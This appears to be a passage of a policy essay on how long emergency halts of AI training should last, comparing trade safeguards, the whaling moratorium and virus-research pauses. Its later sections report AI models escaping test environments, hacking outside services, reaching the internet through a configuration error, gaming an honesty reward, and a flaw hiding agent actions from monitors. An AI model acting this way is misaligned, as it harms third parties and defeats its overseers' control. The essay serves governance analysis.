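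On 10 November 2003 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, ruled that the safeguard broke the Agreement. The three-year protection from retaliation covers only safeguards that follow the rules, so the EU would have been free to act in mid-December. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, more than fifteen months early. He said the industry had used the time to restructure and economic conditions had changed. The US trade commission had also sent him its mid-term report in September. The threat of retaliation was therefore probably not his only reason, but it fits the timing best.

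The solar safeguard lasted much longer. On 7 February 2018 President Trump imposed a 30% tariff on imported solar panels, which was to fall by five points a year to 15%. China challenged it at the WTO, and a panel ruled for the United States in 2021, although governments had lost almost every earlier dispute over whether "unforeseen developments" had caused a surge in imports. In February 2022, after a new finding by the trade commission, President Biden extended the safeguard for four years. The tariff had halved over the first term, but in the second it started at 14.75% and fell by only a quarter of a point a year to 14%. The Agreement sets no minimum pace, so a government can meet the duty to loosen a safeguard with a token cut.

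The safeguard reached the eight-year limit on 6 February 2026. By then the United States had imposed anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar imports from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which had been its main suppliers. Those duties came from separate investigations and have no limit on how long they can last.

### The European Union's steel safeguard

The EU imposed a provisional safeguard on steel in July 2018, partly because it feared that new American tariffs would divert steel to Europe. It adopted the full safeguard on 31 January 2019, days before the provisional one reached its 200-day limit. The EU charged an extra 25% duty on imports of each type of steel above a quota. The first term ran to June 2021, and the European Commission extended it to June 2024 and then to June 2026.

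The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1782* (2024) explains the second extension. Fourteen member states asked for it. The Commission collected data from more than 100 steel producers and found that their profits had fallen from 9.4% of turnover in 2021 to 0.3% in 2023 and they were using only 67% of their capacity. Some importers and exporters objected that imports had also fallen, by 17% over the same period. The Commission answered that an extension does not require a new surge, only a likelihood that imports would rise and cause serious injury if the safeguard lapsed.

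That is a reasonable reading, since a working safeguard should keep imports down, but it requires the authority to predict what would happen without the restriction, and such a prediction is hard to refute. The test of whether the industry was adjusting was also hard to fail. Critics said that producers were modernising mainly because environmental law required it, and the Commission replied that cleaner and more efficient plants are more competitive whatever the motive. The Commission was also judging its own work, since it had proposed the safeguard and defended it for six years.

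By 2024, loosening had made the quotas about 25% larger than in 2019, while demand for steel had fallen. Importers used only 47% of the available quota in the first nine months of the safeguard year, though some popular quotas still ran out early. The Commission responded by slowing the quotas' yearly growth from 4% to 1%, as MiningSEE (2024) reported, and then to 0.1% from July 2025, which left the safeguard barely loosening.

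The safeguard lapsed on 30 June 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026) replaced it the next day. The regulation raised the duty on imports above the quotas from 25% to 50%. It set the quotas at 18.3 million tonnes a year, on average 47% below the old ones, according to Mondaq's *EU Steel Overcapacity Regulation* (2026). The law has no end date. The Commission must evaluate it by June 2029 and every three years afterwards, but no vote has to follow. The Commission may adjust the quotas within set limits for five years. Unlike the old safeguard, which expired by default, this power renews itself unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects.

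The waiting period would have barred another safeguard on the same steel until about the middle of 2034. The EU avoided it by using Article XXVIII of the GATT, which lets a government permanently change its tariff commitments through renegotiation. Partners who refuse the new terms may withdraw concessions in return. The Brussels Times' *EU steel quotas take effect as sharp tariffs loom for over-limit imports* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, a "significant number" of partners had provisionally accepted their quotas. The Commission set the first distribution of quotas under the law's urgent procedure, which required member states to vote within 14 days and limited the rules to six months.

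### What the cap did that a vote would not

The cap applied no matter how bad the steel market was. In 2024 the Commission saw no sign that the reasons for the safeguard would fade by 2026. According to the preamble to the new regulation, the world's surplus steelmaking capacity is expected to grow from 602 million tonnes in 2024 to 721 million in 2027. Given these figures, a body with the power to vote on another extension would probably have approved one.

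The case for the cap is that a safeguard gives an industry time to adapt, so a problem that is still growing after eight years calls for a permanent policy, which should go through a more demanding procedure. That happened in the EU. The Commission had extended the safeguard by executive regulation, but only the Parliament and the Council could pass the replacement, and the EU also had to negotiate with its trading partners. Ackerman feared that officials would break the law when time ran out under Poland's cap, but that did not happen here either.

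The replacement was still a much tighter restriction. An extended safeguard could not have become stricter and would have had to keep loosening, but those rules stopped applying when the safeguard ended. The EU might have left the safeguard system even without a cap, because one of its complaints was that the quotas had grown too large. But anyone who wants a cap to end a restriction should also limit how strict its replacement can be.

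Britain's version of the safeguard showed that a cap in years needs a clear start date. Britain took the measure over from the EU and imposed it in its own name in 2021. An eight-year limit counted from then would have run to 2029, but Britain treated June 2026 as the end, according to Eurometal's *UK extends safeguard, Ukraine suspension to 2026*. In a footnote to its table of safeguards, the WTO takes no position on when Britain's measure began.

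### How often safeguards reach the limit

The WTO's tables show the number of investigations and measures by country, but not how long each safeguard lasted. A rough tally for the United States comes to eight safeguards. Bown and Crowley count five between 1995 and 2001, and the country imposed three more by 2018, on steel, washing machines and solar panels. Only the solar safeguard reached the cap. The one on washing machines ended after five years, in February 2023, and none of the others lasted much longer than three.

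Protection from retaliation also runs out after three years, which suggests that the threat of retaliation did more than the cap to keep these safeguards short. The tally is small and covers a country that has many other ways to restrict imports, but it shows that governments do not automatically use all the time the rules allow.

Anti-dumping duties make a useful comparison because governments can renew them any number of times. They lapse after five years unless a review finds that dumping or injury would probably continue or return. An American anti-dumping measure of 1978 on Japanese steel strand was still in force more than forty years later. *The Impact of PTAs on the Duration of Antidumping Protection* finds that such measures have come to last markedly longer, mostly because the longest cases, which a cap would rule out, have grown longer.

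Governments have also used anti-dumping duties far more often than safeguards. WTO figures in Xinhua's *WTO releases statistics on safeguard measures* (2005) show 68 safeguards and 1,729 anti-dumping measures between 1995 and mid-2005. The cap may be one reason, but another may be that a safeguard normally has to cover imports from every country, while an anti-dumping duty can target a few foreign firms.

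Governments have recently opened more safeguard investigations. IELP Blog's *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts four new investigations in 2022, 14 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 by June, which put the year on course to pass the record of 34 set in 2002. Australia and Canada were among the countries opening them, although the WTO's *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member* shows only four investigations by each from 1995 to 2023. If many of these investigations lead to four-year safeguards, governments will have to make many decisions on extensions around 2030, and there will be better evidence about the cap a few years later.

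### The national security route

In March 2018 President Trump put a 25% tariff on most imported steel under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He could instead have asked for a new safeguard, as Bush had done in 2002. Section 232 sets no end date and requires neither loosening nor compensation. Trump doubled the rate to 50% in June 2025, and the tariff has now lasted longer than the eight years allowed for a safeguard.

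The EU argued that the tariff was in effect a safeguard, and in June 2018 it retaliated under the safeguard rules with duties on American goods, including whiskey and motorcycles. WTO panels later rejected this view in disputes between the United States and China. Article 11 excludes measures taken under other parts of the GATT, and the United States had relied on Article XXI, the national security exception. A government can therefore avoid the cap by choosing a different legal basis for its restriction.

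In December 2022 WTO panels also found that the security exception did not justify the tariff. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020 because the United States blocked appointments, so the ruling has had no legal effect. The tariff made it harder for others to let their own restrictions end. When the European Commission extended the EU safeguard in 2024, it cited the risk that steel bound for the United States would be diverted to the EU. In 2026 the EU raised its duty to 50%, partly to match the tariffs in other large markets.

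South Africa made a similar choice when it used its disaster law in 2020. Hard caps and escalators work only if they cover any measure with substantially the same effect, whatever law the government invokes. States would resist such a rule most strongly on national security, which is also the most likely ground for restricting AI.

A less ambitious rule would make the alternatives more burdensome. When the EU used Article XXVIII, it had to bargain with its partners, so the cap had some effect even though the restriction continued. Section 232 required no such bargaining. A treaty on AI could let states keep their security powers but require any state that uses them to prolong an expired halt to publish its evidence and pay the company's costs.

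### What would suit a halt of AI training

Several of these rules could carry over to AI. An agency that ordered a provisional halt could have to reimburse the company's costs if the full inquiry found no danger, much as importers get their tariffs back. Days under the provisional halt should count towards any cap. The halt could also ease in steps, but the rules would need to set a minimum size for each step, since tiny changes satisfied the duty to loosen under both the American and the European safeguards.

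The fresh finding would have to be different for a halt of AI training. In trade, an industry that fails to adjust loses its protection, so it has a reason to adjust. A company under a halt would want the halt to end, so if the halt lapsed whenever the company had made no progress on safety, the company would gain by doing nothing. The agency should instead have to show, at each renewal, what tests it has run since the previous renewal and what it still needs to learn.

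Compensation suits a halt better than retaliation does. If a state whose company had to stop training could retaliate by suspending an equivalent obligation, it would probably let another dangerous run go ahead. Monetary payments avoid this, and they could begin at the first extension, so that the cost of ordering a halt stays low at first and rises if the halt is prolonged.

A waiting period would stop an agency from ending a halt and ordering the same one again the next day. But a strict one could also shield a company from a new halt even if its model had become more dangerous. The waiting period should therefore block a new halt based on the old evidence but allow one based on new test results.

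Safeguard periods are too long for halts of AI training. Safeguards run for years because rebuilding a steel industry takes years, but a training run takes weeks or months. Even a provisional safeguard of 200 days could last longer than the run it was meant to interrupt. With the invented figures used earlier, a 200-day halt would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded about 22%, a four-year halt only above about 68%, and an eight-year halt only above about 81%. An agency with evidence that strong would have little need for an emergency procedure.

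## What applies when a temporary halt expires

When a trade safeguard reaches its eight-year limit, it ends, and imports enter on the old terms unless the government can restrict them under another law. A halt of AI training also needs a rule for what applies when it expires. The hypothetical council of 35 states may not have decided by then, because neither side has the votes, the members are still bargaining, or the testers have not finished.

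### Four defaults

The simplest default is that work resumes, and the company may restart the training run without asking anyone. The opposite default is that the halt continues until the council votes to end it. The treaty can also let work resume under conditions set in advance, such as a ceiling on computation, access for inspectors and a ban on releasing the model. Or it can pass the decision to another body, such as a court or a technical panel. That body can also deadlock or miss its deadline, so the treaty still needs one of the other three defaults as a backstop.

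The default affects the outcome even if the council decides in time. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums on public spending. A school board, for example, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls the "reversion point". The board wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want. Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The board can get nearly 120 if the fallback is 80, and nearly 200 if the fallback is zero, because rejecting the proposal would then leave the schools with no money.

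Most voters may therefore be better off if the board can levy some tax without their approval, since that raises the fallback and weakens the board's threat. In Oregon, each school district's fallback grew by 6% a year from a base tied to its 1916 spending, so a board's bargaining power depended partly on how much the district had spent that year.

The same reasoning applies to the council. Suppose its options lie on a scale from 0 (an unconditional restart) to 100 (a complete halt), with increasingly strict conditions in between, and each member prefers whichever option is nearer its own ideal. The median member's ideal is 40, the eighth most lenient member's is 5, and the eighth strictest member's is 90. The table gives the approximate range of outcomes a proposer could get the council to approve.

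| If the council does not decide | Default on the scale | Reachable with 18 votes | Reachable with 28 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work resumes | 0 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 10 |
| Work resumes under conditions | 30 | 30 to 50 | 30 only |
| Another body decides, and members expect 60 | 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 only |
| The halt continues | 100 | 0 to 100 | 80 to 100 |

With a simple majority, an extreme default gives the most power to whoever makes the proposal. If work resumes by default, a director who wants strict controls can get a strictness level of nearly 80, almost twice the median member's ideal of 40, because the alternative is no control. If the halt continues by default, the company's home state can propose an unconditional restart and win, because the median member likes an open-ended halt even less. A default near the middle leaves both with little to gain.

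At an 80% threshold, the default largely determines the outcome, because eight members can block any proposal that moves far from it. If work resumes by default, the company's home state and seven allies can end the halt by refusing every renewal. If the halt continues by default, the eight strictest members can keep it in place by refusing every proposal to lift it. The Iran snapback also relied on the default favoring those who could block a vote. If the question passes to another body, the side that expects to win there has a reason to prevent agreement in the council.

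Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote on a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Members of a real council can offer amendments and trade votes, which weakens the proposer, but the default still determines what each side gets if the proposal fails.

Keeping the halt in force by default can also make it harder to impose. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) describes a model by Dziuda and Loeper in which one legislator has the decisive vote on introducing a measure and another has the decisive vote on repealing it. The first legislator is less willing to support the measure if they expect to lose control of it. In the invented council, a member whose ideal is 40 might confirm a one-month halt, but not one that the eight strictest members could prolong for years.

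### When the council is deadlocked

A deadlocked council cannot act on the evidence, so the drafters need a rule that works without a vote. The comparison of expected costs that can justify a short first order also works here. Let *p* be the chance that the run is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, *C* the cost of each further period of halt if the run is safe, and *n* the number of periods the deadlock lasts. Staying halted is cheaper when

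*pL* > (1 − *p*)*nC*

Suppose that *p* is 2%, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. The expected loss from resuming is then 20, however long the deadlock lasts. The expected loss from staying halted is 4.9 if the deadlock lasts one period and 24.5 if it lasts five. Resuming therefore has the lower expected loss if the deadlock lasts more than about four periods.

Drafters can't know in advance how many periods (*n*) a deadlock will last, but they can estimate it. If a council has a one-in-five chance of ending the deadlock in each period, its deadlocks last five periods on average, and resuming leads to smaller losses in the example. The same evidence would support continuing the halt if the council usually settles within a period or two.

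A council that asks in each period only whether to wait for one more would compare 20 with 4.9 every time and never let the run resume. It would wrongly assume each time that the deadlock was about to end, when members who have failed to agree for four periods will probably fail again in the fifth.

As with a first order, the comparison assumes that the extra time prevents the loss rather than postponing it. If the halt has a chance *q* of preventing the loss, the left side of the rule becomes *pqL*, and in the example even one more period of halt is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 25%. Delaying a disaster by a month has some value, but far less than a quarter of the value of preventing it. A treaty that keeps a halt in force during a deadlock should therefore also require somebody to keep working on the problem.

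### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to ban commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set the catch limits at zero for that season "and thereafter". They gave the ban no end date, but required the Commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other catch limits.

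Article III of the whaling treaty (published by the Dutch government as *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946) requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting to change a catch limit. In 1982, 32 members voted for or against the ban on commercial whaling, so it needed 24 votes, and it got 25. The same majority is needed to lift the ban, so on the same turnout nine members could defeat any attempt to do so.

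The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) updated the season dates and kept the zero catch limits. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported a compromise that would keep the ban until the following April and seemed to bring its end closer. In 1994 the Commission accepted a cautious method of calculating catches that its scientists had devised, but it did not use the method because members could not agree on how to inspect the whalers. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) still left the limits unchanged. In 2018 Japan proposed to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 27 votes to 41.

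States that wanted to hunt whales found other ways to do so, by objecting to the limit or leaving the International Whaling Commission. A member that objects in time to a new limit is not bound by it. The Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages that took effect in 1987 and 1988, but Norway and Russia never did. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

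Opponents of whaling can reasonably call the ban a success, since it protected depleted stocks while the science was uncertain. But the promised reassessment changed nothing because it had no automatic effect. A halted party with no realistic way to end a halt by vote has a strong reason to leave the treaty. In AI, the states with the most to gain by leaving would be those that host the largest developers.

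The Commission used the opposite default for a sanctuary in the Indian Ocean, where in 1979 it had banned commercial whaling for ten years. Its 1989 amendment, reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989), extended the ban only "until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise". Supporters then needed another three-quarters majority to keep the ban, and in 1992 they won one that extended it with no end date. This is a weak test of expiry by default, because the general moratorium already covered those waters and members had little to lose by agreeing.

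### Pauses in virus research

In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The news caused alarm. On 20 January 2012 a group of 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, so that governments could review their policies and scientists could explain the reasons for the research.

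The pause was due to end after 60 days, in March 2012, with work resuming. Governments had not finished settling their rules by then, and the researchers chose to continue the pause, probably because they needed the goodwill of the governments that paid for their laboratories. They declared it over on 23 January 2013, a little more than a year after it began, and only for countries that had settled their rules. They asked colleagues who worked in the United States or with American money to keep waiting, and the US government published its funding criteria the next month.

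The US government imposed a longer pause on 17 October 2014. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, if researchers could expect them to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department created a panel to review the riskiest proposals. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. He also writes that the government continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the pause, though US health officials have denied that this work met the definition.

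President Trump ordered another suspension on 5 May 2025, one day before a new oversight policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials completed a replacement policy, due in 120 days. The 2 September 2025 deadline passed without a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay.

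The replacement policy appeared on 20 July 2026, 321 days late, but the suspension continued. Under the policy (United States Government, 2026), it lasts until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. The policy allowed 90 days for the review body, until 18 October, and 120 days for guidance to research institutions, until 17 November, though another passage gives departments 180 days. A National Institutes of Health notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), confirms that the suspension will lift once the guidance and review body are in place.

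Even after that, flagged projects will not resume automatically. The review body will check whether each one meets the definition of dangerous research, and federal agencies may not fund any that do. The body should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable". A project that NIH suspended in July 2025 could therefore easily wait until 2027 for an answer. In effect, the default changed from a continued halt to a decision by another body, with a permanent ban on part of the work.

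The suspension continued whether or not officials finished the policy, so they lost nothing by being late, and the scientists whose grants had stopped could do little to hurry them. Individual laboratories were better off keeping their projects off the list. NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025, and critics complained that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk, while almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed this research, accused the NIH officials who manage virology grants of failing to report dangerous projects. If he is right, the suspension stopped mostly harmless work and missed the work it was meant to stop.

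The 2026 policy is meant to deter concealment. A researcher whose work may meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. It is still unclear how strictly officials will read the definition. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

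### Rivals who keep training

The best argument for letting an AI training run resume by default is that competitors may not have stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a worldwide halt, estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

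Rivals affect both sides of the deadlock rule. They raise *C*, because a company that waits loses its lead as well as its time, and they lower *q*, because a rival may build an equally dangerous model during the halt. If rivals' progress alone cut *q* to 20%, the halt in the example would not be worth extending by even one period. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country, not that the company should resume. A worldwide halt would remove most of the problem. If the halt covers only one company's run, the problem remains, and an unlimited halt by default is hard to justify unless the agency can also stop similar runs elsewhere.

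### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument for keeping the halt in force is that wrongly extending it does less lasting harm than wrongly ending it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a company can normally restart a run from where it stopped, and money can make up for much of the delay. A dangerous model might do harm that has no remedy. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment or AI-assisted attacks, but not AI systems capable of taking control from people permanently.

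With a loss that large, the deadlock rule almost always favours the halt. If *L* were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a 2% chance of danger would justify staying halted for about 4,000 periods. This is an argument for halting, but it is also a weakness in the rule, because anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe could keep any run halted indefinitely. The estimate of *p* therefore has to be specific to the run and the loss. A test showing that this model helps users break into computer systems supports a large *L* for cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence about the chance that the model will take control from humanity. The agency should have to state which harm it fears and what evidence connects the run to that harm.

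### Who holds the evidence

The developer has the training records, the test results and the model itself. If work resumes by default, a developer with bad results has a reason to answer the agency slowly, because it only has to wait for the halt to expire. If the halt continues by default, the developer has to persuade somebody to end it, so it has a reason to supply evidence, or at least the evidence in its favour.

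The investigators have the opposite incentive. They must finish their tests in time to keep a halt that would otherwise lapse, but if the halt continues by default, they can be late without consequences for themselves, as the American officials were with the virus policy. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, does not let a halted run resume without the agency's approval. For a smaller run that has not yet started, 30 days without a response from the agency normally counts as approval.

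American merger law puts pressure on both the companies and the government. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If the reviewing agency asks for more documents within that time, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. They may then merge unless the agency goes to court to stop them. Companies therefore prolong their own wait by holding back documents, and the agency loses its power to delay them if it does nothing.

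A halt could work similarly if days counted towards its expiry only once the developer had handed over what the agency asked for. To prevent endless requests, the treaty could allow the agency one full request for documents at the start and later ones only if the first set revealed something new. The two sides would still disagree about whether the developer had complied, but a small panel could settle that narrow factual question in a few days. Referring this question to another body therefore makes more sense than referring the decision on the halt as a whole.

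### Resuming under conditions

If the deadlock lasts, imposing conditions on training offers a compromise. Suppose monitoring and a ban on release would reduce the loss caused by a dangerous run from 1,000 to 250, and a safe developer's loss from 5 to 1 per period. The table compares the average losses if a run has a 2% chance of being dangerous.

| Length of the deadlock | Work resumes freely | Work resumes under conditions | Halt continues |
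|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 periods | 20 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 periods | 20 | 9.9 | 24.5 |

Continuing the halt does the least harm if the council settles the matter within one period, but replacing it with conditions is better if the deadlock lasts longer. A drafter who expects most deadlocks to be short could keep the halt in force for one more period and then switch to conditions. How long a period should be depends mainly on how fast testers can work. The conditions might also ease over time, as trade safeguards must.

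If the conditions that apply on expiry are near the middle of the range, states on both sides also gain less by refusing to compromise. A home state that refuses every compromise would still have inspectors in its company's data centre, and a state that wants a rival's run stopped could not keep it halted by refusing to vote for anything else.

These results depend on the conditions working, and the drafters have to write them before they know what the danger will be. The ban on release would do little if the model could cause harm during training, for instance by escaping the computers the company runs it on. Inspectors might notice too late or not understand what they saw. The director's first order should therefore identify whether the danger comes from using the model or from training it. If it comes from training, the conditions would not prevent most of the loss, and the treaty would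 have to either continue the halt or let the run restart with little protection.

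## How long a halt of AI training should last

A halt should last long enough to learn whether the danger is real, whatever rule applies when it expires. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or postponed parts of their own training five times, four of them after security incidents or warnings. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, so these were not emergency orders, but they are the best evidence so far of how long a halt must last to be useful.

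### What a halt interrupts

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. Evaluation tests what the model can do. Staff also use new models before public release, often to write code or help build the next model.

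The danger differs between these stages. A model in pre-training mostly processes text, so the worry is what it will be able to do later or that somebody will steal it. In RL and in many evaluations, the model runs code and uses tools, so it can do harm while it is still being developed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic's models also gained access to real computer systems that summer, during cybersecurity evaluations rather than training. An order that stopped only "training" would not have prevented either incident.

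A halted run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and of the state of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February in which a model called Mythos Preview picked up unwanted habits during reinforcement learning. It began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training, losing three days of training. A halt that later proves unnecessary loses less training than that, so its main drawbacks are delay and idle hardware.

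Saved work does lose value during a long halt, because newer methods make it cheaper to reproduce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of the same training by about half in six months and three-quarters in a year. A company halted for six months halfway through a run might therefore find it as cheap to start again with newer methods as to finish. After a two-week halt, the saved work would have lost only about 5% of its value. These calculations assume that progress is smooth and that the developer can't add the new methods to the old run, so the real loss is probably smaller.

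The checkpoint also lets investigators test the model that caused the alarm. But people can still use or steal the checkpoint, so an order has to cover the saved copies as well as the chips.

### How long runs and investigations take

Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, a run at the end of 2026 would take about five and a half months. Epoch AI projects longer runs, reaching about nine months around 2027. After that, it expects developers to gain more by waiting for better chips and algorithms than by training for longer.

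A two-week halt would lengthen a 90-day run by about 16%, and a six-month halt would triple its length. The figures for run length give one total per model, so they do not show how long a single stage such as RL lasts.

Outside evaluators have often had to work within the time that companies allowed. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, about three weeks with its o3 model before releasing it in April 2025. METR noted that this was relatively short, and no one had alleged a problem with the model. Three weeks is therefore closer to a minimum than to the time a full investigation needs.

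An investigation after an incident has to find out how it happened and why the model behaved badly, and the second takes much longer. In September, OpenAI took less than two weeks to find out how a model had got onto the internet and close the gap. Anthropic disclosed its evaluation incidents on 30 July, and on 31 August it was still working out whether the models had known that they were attacking real systems. To do so, it was rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and inspecting their internal states.

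Fixing flaws in training can take about a month. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, from broken tasks to ones that rewarded cheating. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use.

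### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced OpenAI's first pause, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the restart of the company's largest run. The table also includes the work that Anthropic stopped in August and the start date it postponed in November.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
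| OpenAI, by August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Models' unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Software that detects and blocks escape attempts; human review of some environments |
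| OpenAI, September | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | RL and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Tests by AI agents, software repairs and tighter network limits |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | The company's satisfaction with its progress on safety |

OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted their work in stages after the summer's incidents. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters. It then decided workload by workload whether to resume. By 1 September it had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by 31 August but kept some environments closed until people could review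 them. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause.

OpenAI's stated condition for the largest run changed slightly. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before going ahead. When it explained the restart two weeks later, it cited new requirements for the training environment. It also published results on the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials and Astra never did. But the run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, whose behaviour these tests could not measure.

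The September pause ended on 1 October. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company then fixed these problems and resumed training. The pause lasted only 11 days, but its length depended on what the agents found.

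OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in a separate review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An emergency order could require independent verification of such repairs before training restarts.

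Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because training had not begun. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January and assigned technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Delaying a run before it starts costs less than interrupting it, since the company has not yet set aside the chips and can plan other work for them.

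Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of the company's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her view that slowing down means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. She is right about the purpose, because a company that waits 60 days without fixing anything is no safer afterward. But if a halt ends only when someone is satisfied that the standard has been met, its length depends on who makes that judgment.

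*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects to Anthropic's delay on the grounds that nobody outside the company knew the original start date, nobody will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the company did postpone something, since its October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An emergency order can combine a safety standard with an end date. The halt would end early if the company met the standard, and otherwise on that date unless a vote had extended it.

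### The six-month letter

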